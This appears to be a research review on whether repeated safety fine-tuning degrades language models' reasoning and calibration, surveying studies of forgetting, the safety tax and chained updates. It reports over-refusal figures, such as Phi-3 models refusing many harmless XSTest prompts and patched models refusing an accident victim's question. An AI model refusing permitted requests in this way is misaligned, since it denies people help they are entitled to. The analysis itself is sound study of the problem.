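# Does repeated safety patching erode a language model's abilities and calibration?

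## Safety patches and the case that they do damage

A safety patch is a small update that makes a language model refuse, or answer safely, one class of requests it used to handle badly. Testing before release never finds every failure. Users find some of the rest, as do red teams, groups whose job is to attack a model before outsiders do. A widely used model can therefore accumulate many patches. Each one changes the same network that writes code, recalls facts and estimates how likely its answers are to be correct, so repeated patching might gradually make the model worse at those things.

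The word "patch" comes from software maintenance. In *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) wrote of "issuing patches" to models after deployment. Vendors have a commercial motive to patch because, according to *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025), they often release a major version only once or twice a year, which leaves known holes open for months. But the comparison with software fails when it comes to containing a change. A programmer who fixes one function can check that the other files have not changed. A neural network has no such files, because what it has learned is spread across its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, with no boundary between the weights for chemistry questions and those for cooking questions.

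### How developers make a patch

In 2023 the New Zealand supermarket Pak'nSave released a "Meal-bot" that generated recipes from the ingredients users entered. When the political commentator Liam Hehir entered water, bleach and ammonia, the bot gave him instructions for an "aromatic water mix". Newshub reported the story in *Pak'nSave's AI meal bot suggests recipes for toxic gas and poisonous meals* (2023), and SBS noted that mixing bleach and ammonia releases toxic chloramine gas. According to the NZ Herald, the supermarket promised to "keep fine-tuning" the tool, though it may not have meant the term in its technical sense.

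If a developer does mean it technically, they collect prompts that trigger the failure and pair each with a refusal or a safer answer, in this case perhaps a warning never to combine the two. They then train the model by one of three methods, or by several in sequence.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further on prompts paired with the desired answers. For a prompt $x$ and a desired answer $y$, it lowers the loss

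$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $y_t$ is the $t$-th token (a word or a piece of one) of the answer. The loss falls as the model puts more probability on each token of the refusal.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) works from pairs of answers to the same prompt: a preferred one, $y_w$, and a rejected one, $y_l$, which can be the very answer that caused the complaint. Its loss is

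$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before the update, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. Training lowers this loss by making the good answer more likely and the bad one less likely than they were under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

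Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needs more machinery. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, lay out the usual steps. People compare pairs of answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains on answers it samples itself, so as to raise

$$R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

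$R$ is the reward model's score. The second term penalizes drift. Its logarithm, averaged over the model's own answers, equals the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

Even within a single patch, the choice of training method affects the side effects. Arif and colleagues found that SFT alone kept the text fluent but improved safety little, while DPO alone improved safety but degraded the text. Running SFT first and then DPO improved safety and kept the text fluent. They also discarded training pairs if the two answers differed little in safety or the "preferred" answer was itself unsafe. They trained a short prefix placed before the prompt and froze the model's weights, so the result may not carry over exactly to ordinary fine-tuning.

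None of these objectives has a term for prompts outside the training set. DPO and RLHF keep the model close to its earlier version, but only on the prompts they train on. The model's answer to a question about lemonade therefore depends on how the weight changes made for bleach prompts carry over, and on what other data the developer mixed in.

### Chaining, retraining and merging

A developer with fifty patches instead of one has to decide how to apply them together. One option is to chain the updates, training each patch on the weights that the previous one produced. Each step takes little compute because it needs only the new data, but any side effects stay in the weights, and later steps can add to them. Another option is to keep one fixed checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, and retrain from it on all patches so far whenever a new one arrives. The developer can also train each patch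 separately from the same checkpoint and merge the results, usually by averaging the weights.

Developers have retrained models from a fixed starting point for years. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes roughly weekly rounds of fresh feedback in which "we retrain a new model per iteration". *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a computer-operating agent for which every SFT round starts from the same checkpoint, so that improvements come from better data instead of "inherited optimization drift". The drawback, according to *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), is that more frequent updates require training more models from scratch. The paper proposes updating the model incrementally instead.

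Wolf and colleagues directly compared starting points for repeated RLHF, running four rounds on a 410-million-parameter model with a much larger reward model standing in for human judges. Restarting each round from the fixed checkpoint was the most robust choice. With chaining, where each round starts from the previous round's result, the model began later rounds far from the original and learned to exploit flaws in its reward model. Its average score with the simulated judge stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Starting partway between the previous round's start and finish gave steady gains but could not rescue the worst runs. This is good evidence that drift compounds under chaining, but weaker evidence about safety patches, because the model was tiny and every round had the same general goal, whereas a real sequence of patches would have many different ones.

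Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, come closer to the real situation. They took a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been trained as an assistant and added mathematics, coding, tool use and safety. Averaged over seven categories of benchmark, training on the four updates one after another (chaining) scored 45.3, retraining on everything together 47.8, and plain weight averaging 36.9. A design that keeps the updates in separate modules and routes each input among them scored 49.1. Chaining did about as well as retraining on safety (93.1 against 92.8) but worse elsewhere, mostly in chat (38.8 against 43.9) and tool use (40.9 against 45.3). Weight averaging scored only 78.5 on safety, plausibly because it dilutes each update. However, four updates make a short chain, and only one was about safety.

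### Forgetting

Forgetting is a drop in performance on something the model could do before a later update. Meta's team saw this while building Llama 2, a chat model that went through five successive RLHF versions. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the third version, which trained only on samples from the second, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. The team noticed this unintended loss by reading the model's poems, and from then on added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data.

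An average score can miss this kind of loss. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore measure forgetting question by question, as the share of items that a model got right before an update and wrong after it. Suppose a model starts at 80% accuracy, and an update changes 14% of its answers from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by only 10 points, to 70%, although the model forgot 14% of the items.

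Some of those flips are luck. On a multiple-choice test with $k$ options, a model that guesses will sometimes guess right before the update and wrong after it. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of such flips as

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar{a}_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar{a}_{\text{post}})$$

where $\bar{a}$ is accuracy before and after, and they subtract it. With four options and the figures above, that comes to 2%, which leaves 12% forgotten. They warn that even the corrected number need not mean the knowledge has gone; the model may simply no longer bring it out when asked in the usual way.

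Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, applied the same idea to real releases of open models. They call a right answer that turns wrong after an update a negative flip. For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 answered the blue whale, but its successor, Qwen3, answered the howler monkey. On a standard set of programming problems, the older models had solved between 43 and 125, and each of the five updates tested broke 10 to 17 of those solutions. These were general version updates, which usually raise average scores. They provide a baseline for judging safety patches, since updates of any kind break a few answers.

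### Three tests of a narrow patch

A narrow patch changes behaviour on its target class, including rewordings, and nowhere else. The most precise version of this idea comes from model editing, which tries to change single facts inside a trained model. Mitchell and colleagues used the example of a model that still named Theresa May as British prime minister after Boris Johnson had taken over. A good edit has reliability, meaning the model now answers "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" correctly. It also has generality, meaning "Who is the UK PM?" gets the new answer too, and locality, meaning the answer to a question about Messi's football team doesn't change. Mitchell and colleagues measure locality as the average KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs on unrelated inputs.

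Researchers still use these tests under slightly different names, as in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026). *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) calls them "competing metrics" and combines them with a harmonic mean, which stays low if any of the three is low.

Bleach and ammonia illustrate the competition. A patch has to stop the model from giving Hehir his drink recipe. It should also catch a request for the strongest possible home-made cleaner from the same two bottles, a request that uses the chemical names, and a request wrapped in a short story. But the model still needs to answer someone who asks which cleaning products they must never mix and, more urgently, someone who has just mixed these two by accident and wants to know what to do. Both of these prompts share more words with Hehir's than the short story does.

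If the training data contain only dangerous requests, the easiest rule for a model to learn is to refuse whenever bleach and ammonia appear together. That rule blocks most rewordings of the dangerous request, but it also denies help to someone coughing in the bathroom after mixing the two. A rule tied closely to the original wording allows answers to safety questions but misses the same request framed as a short story. A model can handle all these cases correctly if it recognizes what the asker is trying to do, but the patch has to teach that distinction, and examples of refusals alone don't show it.

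Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Detoxification*, tested whether edits meant to make models refuse harmful requests worked on new attacks and left harmless replies unchanged. On Llama-3-8B, an editing method called DINM produced safe responses to 99.4% of attacks that differed from the ones it had trained on, but scored 3.92 out of 100 for keeping replies to harmless instructions the same as before. A simpler fine-tuning method, applied to Mistral-7B, scored 95.4 for preserving harmless replies but blocked 19.8% of new attacks, no better than the unedited model's 20.6%.

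ToxEdit, the paper's own method, scored above 94 on both tests with all three models. It leaves the original weights in place, makes an edited copy of one layer, and uses a small classifier to send only suspicious inputs through the copy. Without the classifier, the harmless-reply score on Llama-3-8B fell from 95.4 to 6.7. So the trade-off is not inevitable, but avoiding it depends on the classifier distinguishing an accident victim's question from a poisoner's.

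### Microsoft's break-fix cycle

Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) is the fullest public account of repeated patching in practice. It describes a "break-fix" cycle applied to Phi-3, a family of small models with 3.8, 7 and 14 billion parameters (mini, small and medium). The developers assembled safety data, trained the models on it with SFT and then DPO, scored the resulting candidates on safety and general quality, and gave the best to an independent red team. The red team's attacks ranged from blunt requests to encoded prompts and long manipulative conversations. The developers used the findings to create new training data and repeated the cycle. At both training stages, they mixed the safety data with the general preference data they were already using.

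Microsoft does not say whether each round started from the previous round's weights. The phrase "gradually fine-tuned" suggests that it did, but the phrase could also describe repeated retraining from one checkpoint.

On prompts from the red team, the finished models produced 75% less harmful content on average than versions without the safety training. That is a large effect, but the red team's findings had also guided the training, so this tests reliability more than generality. The most useful figures on side effects come from XSTest, a set of 200 prompts that a model should refuse and 250 harmless ones that it should answer.

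| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.750 | 0.232 |
| Phi-3-small | 0.965 | 0.264 |
| Phi-3-medium | 0.790 | 0.124 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.955 | 0.216 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.815 | 0.024 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.040 | 0.008 |

Phi-3-small refused nearly every harmful prompt, but also 66 of the 250 harmless ones. Microsoft's team interprets the table as the familiar trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, and most of the models seem to fit that pattern, but Llama-3 does not. It refused slightly more of the harmful prompts than Phi-3-medium but only 6 of the harmless ones, compared with 31 for Phi-3-medium. The team writes that Llama-3 "slightly outperforms" Phi-3-medium, which seems to understate the difference. Whatever caused Phi-3's over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), a model can refuse harmful prompts at a high rate without refusing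 so many harmless ones.

These scores are for the finished models, so they cannot show whether over-refusal grew with each round or was already there after the first. The developers monitored general quality at every checkpoint to make sure that safety training was not degrading the text, but they did not publish ability results for each round.

The evidence from the successor model is also inconclusive. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) mentions "further rounds of safety post-training" after a two-week red-team exercise, but gives ability scores by training stage instead of by safety round. Between SFT and the final model, general knowledge on the MMLU benchmark rose from 82.8 to 84.8, while reading comprehension on DROP fell from 82.8 to 75.5. Both changes are little evidence about the effects of patching, because safety and anti-hallucination data made up only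 1–5% of each DPO stage.

### The argument in four premises

The case that a long run of patches damages a model needs four things to be true:

1. A safety update changes behaviour outside its target.
2. These changes add up over many updates.
3. They reach ability, knowledge and calibration, and not only the model's willingness to answer.
4. Ordinary precautions do not prevent this.

The first has the most direct support, since DINM's edits alone show that it can happen. It is harder to say how often it happens and how much of it comes from the safety content. In the experiment by Morrison and colleagues, the module trained on safety data lowered the chat score from 48.9 to 38.1, while supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, coding and tool use lowered it to between 39 and 41. Any further training of this kind would apparently have caused most of what looks like a heavy safety tax (the loss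 of ability that safety training causes). An experiment without such a comparison cannot separate the effect of the safety content from the effect of further training.

Much of the support for the second premise comes from research on related problems. *Retrievable Gradients* (2026) reports that as Llama-3.1-8B absorbed up to ten thousand new documents into its weights, its performance first rose and then declined, but these were knowledge updates rather than safety patches. *SafeAnchor* (2026) argues that damage compounds over a sequence of updates, but it is concerned with how training on one specialist domain after another erodes safety. Safety training need not erode abilities in the same way. Earlier work that *SafeAnchor* cites found that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of a reply, and such a shallow change may be far easier to erase than abilities that a model acquired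 over trillions of tokens.

How bad the damage would be depends on the third premise. A model that only refuses too often still has its knowledge, and its users can see the refusals and complain. But calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, can get worse without anyone noticing. For example, someone who asks a harmless medical question would get an answer that looks ordinary but is stated with too much confidence.

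Research on continual learning (training one model on a sequence of tasks) offers three main kinds of precaution. Replay mixes earlier or general training material into each update. Regularization penalizes or limits how far the model moves. Parameter isolation confines the update to some of the weights, or to some directions in weight space. Developers already use some of these methods. Microsoft's blend of safety and general data is a mild form of replay, and the KL penalty in RLHF is a form of regularization. An experiment in which a model gets worse after being fine-tuned only on refusals therefore supports the first premise but not the fourth.

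## What one safety update costs in ability

The term "safety tax" comes from *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The paper tests the first premise directly by training a capable model once to refuse harmful requests, then comparing its other abilities before and after.

Huang and colleagues used three reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer: s1.1-32B, LIMO-32B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek-32B). All three started as the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model and were trained to reason on different data. This training had made them less safe. The original Qwen model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of 1,000 test questions, while s1.1 did so for 60.4%.

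The team then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 harmful prompts with safe answers, using one of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, the reasoning before each refusal is always "I should not answer this question!" In SafeChain, which draws on a larger DeepSeek model's answers, the reasoning is long and differs each time. For example, the reasoning for a request for classified details of FBI investigations includes possible motives for asking, the fact that sharing the details would be illegal, and a plan to refuse politely. The team adjusted all the weights, with five passes over the data and a learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) of 5×10⁻⁵.

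The table shows the results for s1.1-32B in percent. AIME 2024 has 30 competition mathematics problems, MATH-500 has 500 mostly easier ones, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1, before safety training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
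| s1.1 after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1 after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but halved the reasoning score, leaving s1.1 worse than the Qwen model it came from. SafeChain lowered the score by 7 points and removed about half of the harmful answers. For the other two models, the team reports only GPQA scores. DirectRefusal lowered DeepSeek-32B's score from 55.6 to 40.4 and LIMO's from 49.5 to 34.9, while SafeChain lowered them by 1 and 8 points, respectively.

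Huang and colleagues conclude that there seems to be an unavoidable trade-off between reasoning and safety. LIMO does not fit that conclusion well, because SafeChain training lowered its reasoning score by 8 points without making it safer. Its rate of harmful answers was 29.5% before and 30.5% after. Similarly, in a sample exchange, s1.1 became less accurate without becoming less willing to answer. When asked for the Spanish f-word, the original model worked out a correct answer. After SafeChain training, it still tried to help but concluded that Spanish has no such word.

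These updates were also much broader than a typical patch. They covered harmful requests in general and restored safety that reasoning training had removed, so they are better evidence of what one update can do than of what a patch for one class of requests usually does.

### Why the more effective data cost more

DirectRefusal probably damages ability by teaching the model to stop reasoning. Reasoning models score well because they work through problems at length, but here the model saw the same six-word thought thousands of times, with no harmless prompts to show when longer reasoning is useful. On GPQA, all three models ended at or below the original Qwen's score of 40.4, roughly what one would expect if the update had stopped them from reasoning. This would also explain why the data worked so well for safety, since a model trained on SafeChain still reasons about a dangerous question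 and sometimes decides to answer it.

Other teams' results partly support this. *RAJ-PGA* (2025) reports that DirectRefusal cut a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's score on science questions from over 95% to about 60%, while the paper's own safety data, designed for reasoning models, largely preserved it. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) removed the reasoning steps from refusals but kept them in answers to harmless prompts. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained this way had a reasoning average of 64.1, compared with 67.6 after training on the full refusals. This 3.5-point loss is small next to 31 points, perhaps because the harmless examples helped the model keep reasoning.

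Short reasoning does not seem harmful in itself. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that short or template-based reasoning made models about as safe as long reasoning did, while omitting reasoning altogether either failed to improve safety or degraded the models' reasoning ability.

### Training answers unlike the model's own

A second explanation starts from an oddity in the original experiment. SafeChain did the least damage to DeepSeek-32B, a close relative of the model that had written SafeChain's answers. Huang and colleagues conjectured that safety data does less harm when it resembles what the model would write anyway. Supervised fine-tuning also teaches the example answers' turns of phrase and habits of layout, which have nothing to do with refusing. If the model would have written much the same text itself, little has to change. (DeepSeek-32B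 also gained little safety, though: its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%.)

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* by having the target model rewrite the safety data in its own words. The model rewrote the working and the final answer of each example separately. If a rewrite exceeded 5,000 tokens or included comments on the rewriting task, they used the original text. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 on either the original or the rewritten data, with the same settings. Besides DirectRefusal, they used STAR-1, in which the working applies written safety policies, and R1-ACT, in which it follows three fixed steps, including an assessment of whether the request is harmful.

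| Safety data | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, rewritten data | Safe responses, original data | Safe responses, rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Before any safety training, the model scored 57.8 on reasoning and 38.3 on safety. Rewriting the data therefore recovered about three-quarters of the reasoning loss from DirectRefusal and more than half of that from R1-ACT, but only a fifth of that from STAR-1. Training on the rewritten data still lowered reasoning by between 9 and 16 points. On the 32-billion-parameter s1.1, the original DirectRefusal data lowered reasoning from 68.4 to 47.0, and the rewritten data lowered it to 60.1.

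In another test with 600 examples, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4% as the share of rewritten examples increased from 0% to 100%. Xie and colleagues also show that as a trained model's accuracy falls, its answers to mathematics problems look less like the original model's. This correlation is weaker evidence than the rewriting test, because a model that has become worse at mathematics will write different answers whatever the cause.

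The rewriting also turns one stock sentence into many different and probably longer ones, so the recovery with DirectRefusal may come as much from variety and length as from familiarity. The tests stopped each response at 5,000 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, s1.1-7B scored 28.7 even before safety training, half the 57.4 of an ordinary Qwen chat model of the same size. It probably often reached the token limit before finishing, in which case the scores partly measure whether a model finishes.

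Lee and colleagues trained a model on its own refusals. They put an instruction to refuse in front of each harmful prompt, kept the responses that a safety classifier accepted, and trained the model to give those responses without the instruction. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning average fell by half a point after training on its own refusals, compared with 22.6 points after training on refusals written by a DeepSeek model of similar size.

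Another result from the same experiments, however, suggests that unfamiliar text alone isn't enough to cause damage. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, with 1 meaning perfectly predictable. For Qwen3-1.7B, its own safety data had a perplexity of 1.55, and STAR-1 had 7.35. Yet the model's reasoning average barely changed after training on STAR-1, going from 64.9 to 65.0.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* that training a model to imitate complete refusals it wrote in advance still does some harm. They compared a model's token probabilities with and without an instruction to be safe. The probabilities differed most in the first 10 tokens of a response, where the model starts to comply ("Sure") or refuse, and the difference faded after about 30 tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning trains on all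 tokens equally. *EOPSA* (2026) similarly reports that about 8% of tokens carry 80% of the training signal, and that stylistic changes unrelated to safety distort general abilities.

Fu and colleagues propose an on-policy method, in which the model trains on responses it samples as it learns. A frozen copy of the model, given an extra instruction, supplies target probabilities for each token, so tokens to which both already assign similar probabilities barely affect the weights. Across five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, reasoning scores averaged 68.3 before safety training. The average fell to 63.8 with SafeChain, to 64.8 with refusals written in advance, and only to 67.9 with the new method.

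Live sampling may not explain the improvement, however. On Qwen3-0.6B, Lee and colleagues kept the pre-written data but trained the model to match the original's full token probabilities on harmless prompts. This raised the reasoning average from 44.0 to 45.5, close to the 45.7 of an on-policy method. Most of the improvement seems to come from the richer training signal.

### Conflicting gradients

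Another account of the loss looks at the weights instead of the text. The gradient of a loss is the direction in weight space in which that loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the safety loss and $g_r$ the gradient of the reasoning loss $L_r$. A small safety step of size $\eta$ changes the reasoning loss by

$$\Delta L_r \approx -\eta \,\langle g_s, g_r \rangle$$

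The inner product $\langle g_s, g_r \rangle$ is positive if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and negative if they oppose each other. When it is negative, each safety step makes reasoning slightly worse, and larger steps make it worse faster.

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, looked for where in a model this happens. Before any safety training, they scored each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. The score multiplies how far the head's safety and general-ability gradients oppose each other by how much switching the head off affects general accuracy compared with refusals. They then trained either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring quarter of the heads and froze the rest.

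On Qwen2.5-7B, training the high-conflict heads reduced average general ability from 76.9 to 54.8, while training the low-conflict heads reduced it only to 73.3. Training the low-conflict heads also improved safety more, from 57.3 to 81.5, compared with 77.3 for the high-conflict heads. Llama-3.1-8B showed a smaller gap in the same direction. On Mistral-7B, training the low-conflict heads again preserved far more ability but improved safety less (65.1 against 70.2).

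This shows that the location of an update matters a great deal. It is less clear that gradient conflict is the reason, because the score also favours heads that general ability depends on. Changing those heads might do damage even if the gradients did not conflict.

The two explanations are compatible. Answers to which a model assigns low probability tend to produce large gradients, which also make the inner product larger. Unfamiliar training data would then make an update larger, but whether the update hurts reasoning would depend on conflict.

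Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, built a training method around the equation. After a short warm-up on 100 examples, the model learns by reinforcement. For harmful prompts, GPT-4o scores whether the working identifies the risk, whether the response contains harmful material, whether the working and the answer agree, and whether the answer offers useful advice. The same training steps include mathematics and coding problems, whose answers a program can check. If the safety gradient conflicts with the reasoning gradient, the method replaces it with

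$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\langle g_s, g_r\rangle}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\, g_r$$

This is the closest vector to $g_s$ that no longer opposes $g_r$.

Sun and colleagues gave safety training to distilled DeepSeek models of three sizes. Average safety scores rose from 31.0 to 82.7 for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 44.0 to 92.8 for the one with 7 billion, and from 65.8 to 94.3 for the one with 14 billion. Average scores on five mathematics, coding and knowledge tests changed by +1.5, −0.7 and +0.5 points, respectively. They also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, whose score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

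The paper's description of the method as "effectively eliminating the safety tax" is too strong. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, 166 competitive coding problems, fell from 39.8 to 33.7, a loss of about ten problems. The mathematical guarantee covers only the first-order effect of each step, leaving a remainder that grows with the square of the learning rate. The method also favors reasoning examples that conflict least with safety, so it may give the least protection to the abilities most at risk.

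The projection itself makes a modest difference. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6 instead of 93.1 on MATH-500, and 32.5 instead of 33.7 on LiveCodeBench. Standard reinforcement learning with a single safety reward, which used no part of this method, lowered average ability by only 1.7, 3.8 and 0.9 points on the three models, though it also improved safety less. Something other than the projection must therefore explain most of the gap between these losses and the 31 points lost in the original experiment. A plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own responses, which are already familiar to it.

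### What the size of the loss depends on

The same safety data can severely damage a model's reasoning or leave it unharmed. Lee and colleagues tested several datasets on four sizes of Qwen3, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The table shows the change in average reasoning score, in points.

| Safety data | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
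| DirectRefusal | −4.3 | −0.9 | −0.2 | +1.9 |
| SafeChain | −5.1 | −3.9 | −0.5 | +2.6 |
| STAR-1 | −3.3 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +2.5 |
| Model's own refusals | −1.0 | −0.5 | +2.7 | +2.3 |

DirectRefusal halved the reasoning score of s1.1-32B but barely lowered that of the 4-billion-parameter model, partly because training all the weights changes a model more than LoRA does. The fairest comparison is SafeChain on Qwen3-0.6B, which lowered MATH-500 accuracy by 14.3 points when Fu and colleagues trained every weight and by 9.3 when Lee and colleagues used LoRA. Full training also improved safety more. After training on its own refusals, the same model gave harmful responses to 7.6% of HarmBench prompts with full training and 40.4% with LoRA.

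LoRA does not guarantee that a model keeps its abilities. When Cai and colleagues applied it to all the attention heads of Qwen2.5-7B, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell from 91.0 to 24.2, even though half of the 10,000 training examples were harmless. Its MMLU score fell only from 68.6 to 67.8. In that experiment, MMLU required only a choice of answer, whereas GSM8K required written working. The model had apparently kept its knowledge but changed how it wrote out solutions, which again suggests that the drop came from what it had learned to imitate.

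The learning rate may also contribute to the loss of ability. The losses on s1.1 occurred at a rate of 5×10⁻⁵, while Fu and colleagues used 1×10⁻⁵ and the reinforcement learning in *SAVeR²* used 5×10⁻⁶. This pattern fits the equation for conflicting gradients, but the models, data and training methods also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate.

Larger models lost less within the Qwen3 family, but size alone gives little protection, since there were losses even at 32 billion parameters. Under LoRA with DirectRefusal, larger distilled DeepSeek models lost more: 0.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 1.5 at 7 billion and 4.7 at 8 billion.

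The amount of safety data matters more, at least for s1.1-7B. Reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as Xie and colleagues increased the number of original DirectRefusal examples through 100, 300 and 600. Ten examples were enough for most of the safety gain, raising the average safety score from 38.3 to 89.3, compared with 99.5 for a thousand. This is encouraging for small patches, since most of the thousand examples apparently lowered accuracy and added little safety. However, the model trained on ten examples still refused about half of a set of harmless prompts, so using less data does not confine refusals to harmful ones.

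### Updates that cost nothing

Several teams have made models much safer with little or no loss of ability. *AdvChain* (2025) tuned two reasoning models, with 7 billion and 4 billion parameters, and tested each on two math benchmarks and one coding benchmark. One score rose slightly and the other five fell by at most 2 points. A LoRA version of the rewriting experiment by Xie and colleagues raised the safety score of s1.1-7B from 38.3 to 98.7, while its reasoning score rose from 57.8 to 59.2. On Qwen3-8B, the on-policy method of Fu and colleagues cut the average rate of harmful responses from 27.3% to 1.9%, and the average ability score rose from 84.0 to 86.6.

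The outright gains are less convincing than the absence of losses. Lee and colleagues found that SafeChain training raised Qwen3-8B's GSM8K score from 85.3 to 93.0, but Fu and colleagues measured the same model at 95.5 before SafeChain training and 94.0 after. The lower starting score probably reflects a problem with output format or length that safety training happened to fix. The gain that Fu and colleagues report for their own method came entirely from coding, where the HumanEval score rose from 82.9 to 93.3. All three mathematics and science scores fell, by between 0.4 and 2.2 points.

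Even so, these results show that safety training doesn't have to make a model worse at reasoning. The first premise, that a safety update reduces ability, is true of some updates and not others. Much of the difference depends on the developer's choices, above all what the training answers look like. However, Harmon and colleagues recommend counting forgetting question by question, and these results are only average scores.

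## Whether the costs add up over many updates

Suppose one patch lowers a model's score on an ability test by 0.02 points, a loss too small to notice. Whether 25 such patches cause a noticeable loss depends on how their changes to the weights combine.

A simple model gives a rough idea. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights before any patching, and assume that they are about as good as they can be for this ability, so that a small move in any direction makes it slightly worse. The loss then grows roughly with the square of the distance moved. For a displacement $\delta$,

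$$L(\theta_0+\delta)-L(\theta_0)\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

where $H$, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If patch $i$ moves the weights by $\delta_i$ and would cost $c_i$ on its own, the patches together cost

$$\sum_{i} c_i+\sum_{i<j}\delta_i^\top H\,\delta_j$$

The second sum covers the interactions between patches. It is zero if the patches move the weights in unrelated directions, and the total damage from 25 patches is then 25 × 0.02 = 0.5 points. If they all move the weights in the same direction, the total displacement is 25 times that of one patch and the damage is 625 times as large, or 12.5 points. If each pair of patches interacts a tenth as strongly as two identical ones would, the damage is 1.7 points, 1.2 of them from the interactions. Patches that move the weights in opposite directions partly cancel out.

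This approximation has three weaknesses. A released model is a compromise among many abilities and is rarely at its best for any one of them, so a patch can improve an ability by luck. The approximation also holds only close to $\theta_0$. Farther away, the loss can rise sharply, or a test score can level off because it cannot fall much below chance. Most seriously, the approximation treats each displacement as fixed in advance. In practice, each patch starts from wherever the last one ended, and its size and direction depend on what the model already does. Fixed displacements add up to the same total in any order, so this assumption is wrong if the order of updates matters.

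### Two or three rounds of safety training

No published experiment appears to have applied ten or more refusal updates in sequence while tracking the model's abilities, and the available safety experiments are much shorter. Microsoft's repeated rounds on Phi-3 could have provided this evidence, but the company published no ability scores by round.

In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) gave a model two rounds of safety training. In each round, they collected prompts that got past the current model's safeguards, paired them with refusals from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and mixed in 20,000 general chats to preserve helpfulness. They started both rounds from the same original model to reduce forgetting. The table shows results from six of their 11 tests, in percent.

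| Test | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 75.4 | 69.5 | 68.5 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 60.1 | 54.0 | 54.1 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 57.2 | 51.2 | 50.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 63.6 | 63.6 | 62.9 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 28.7 | 38.4 | 42.7 |
| ToxiGen (recognizing hate speech) | 41.7 | 50.4 | 52.6 |
| Average of all 11 tests | 56.2 | 56.1 | 56.3 |

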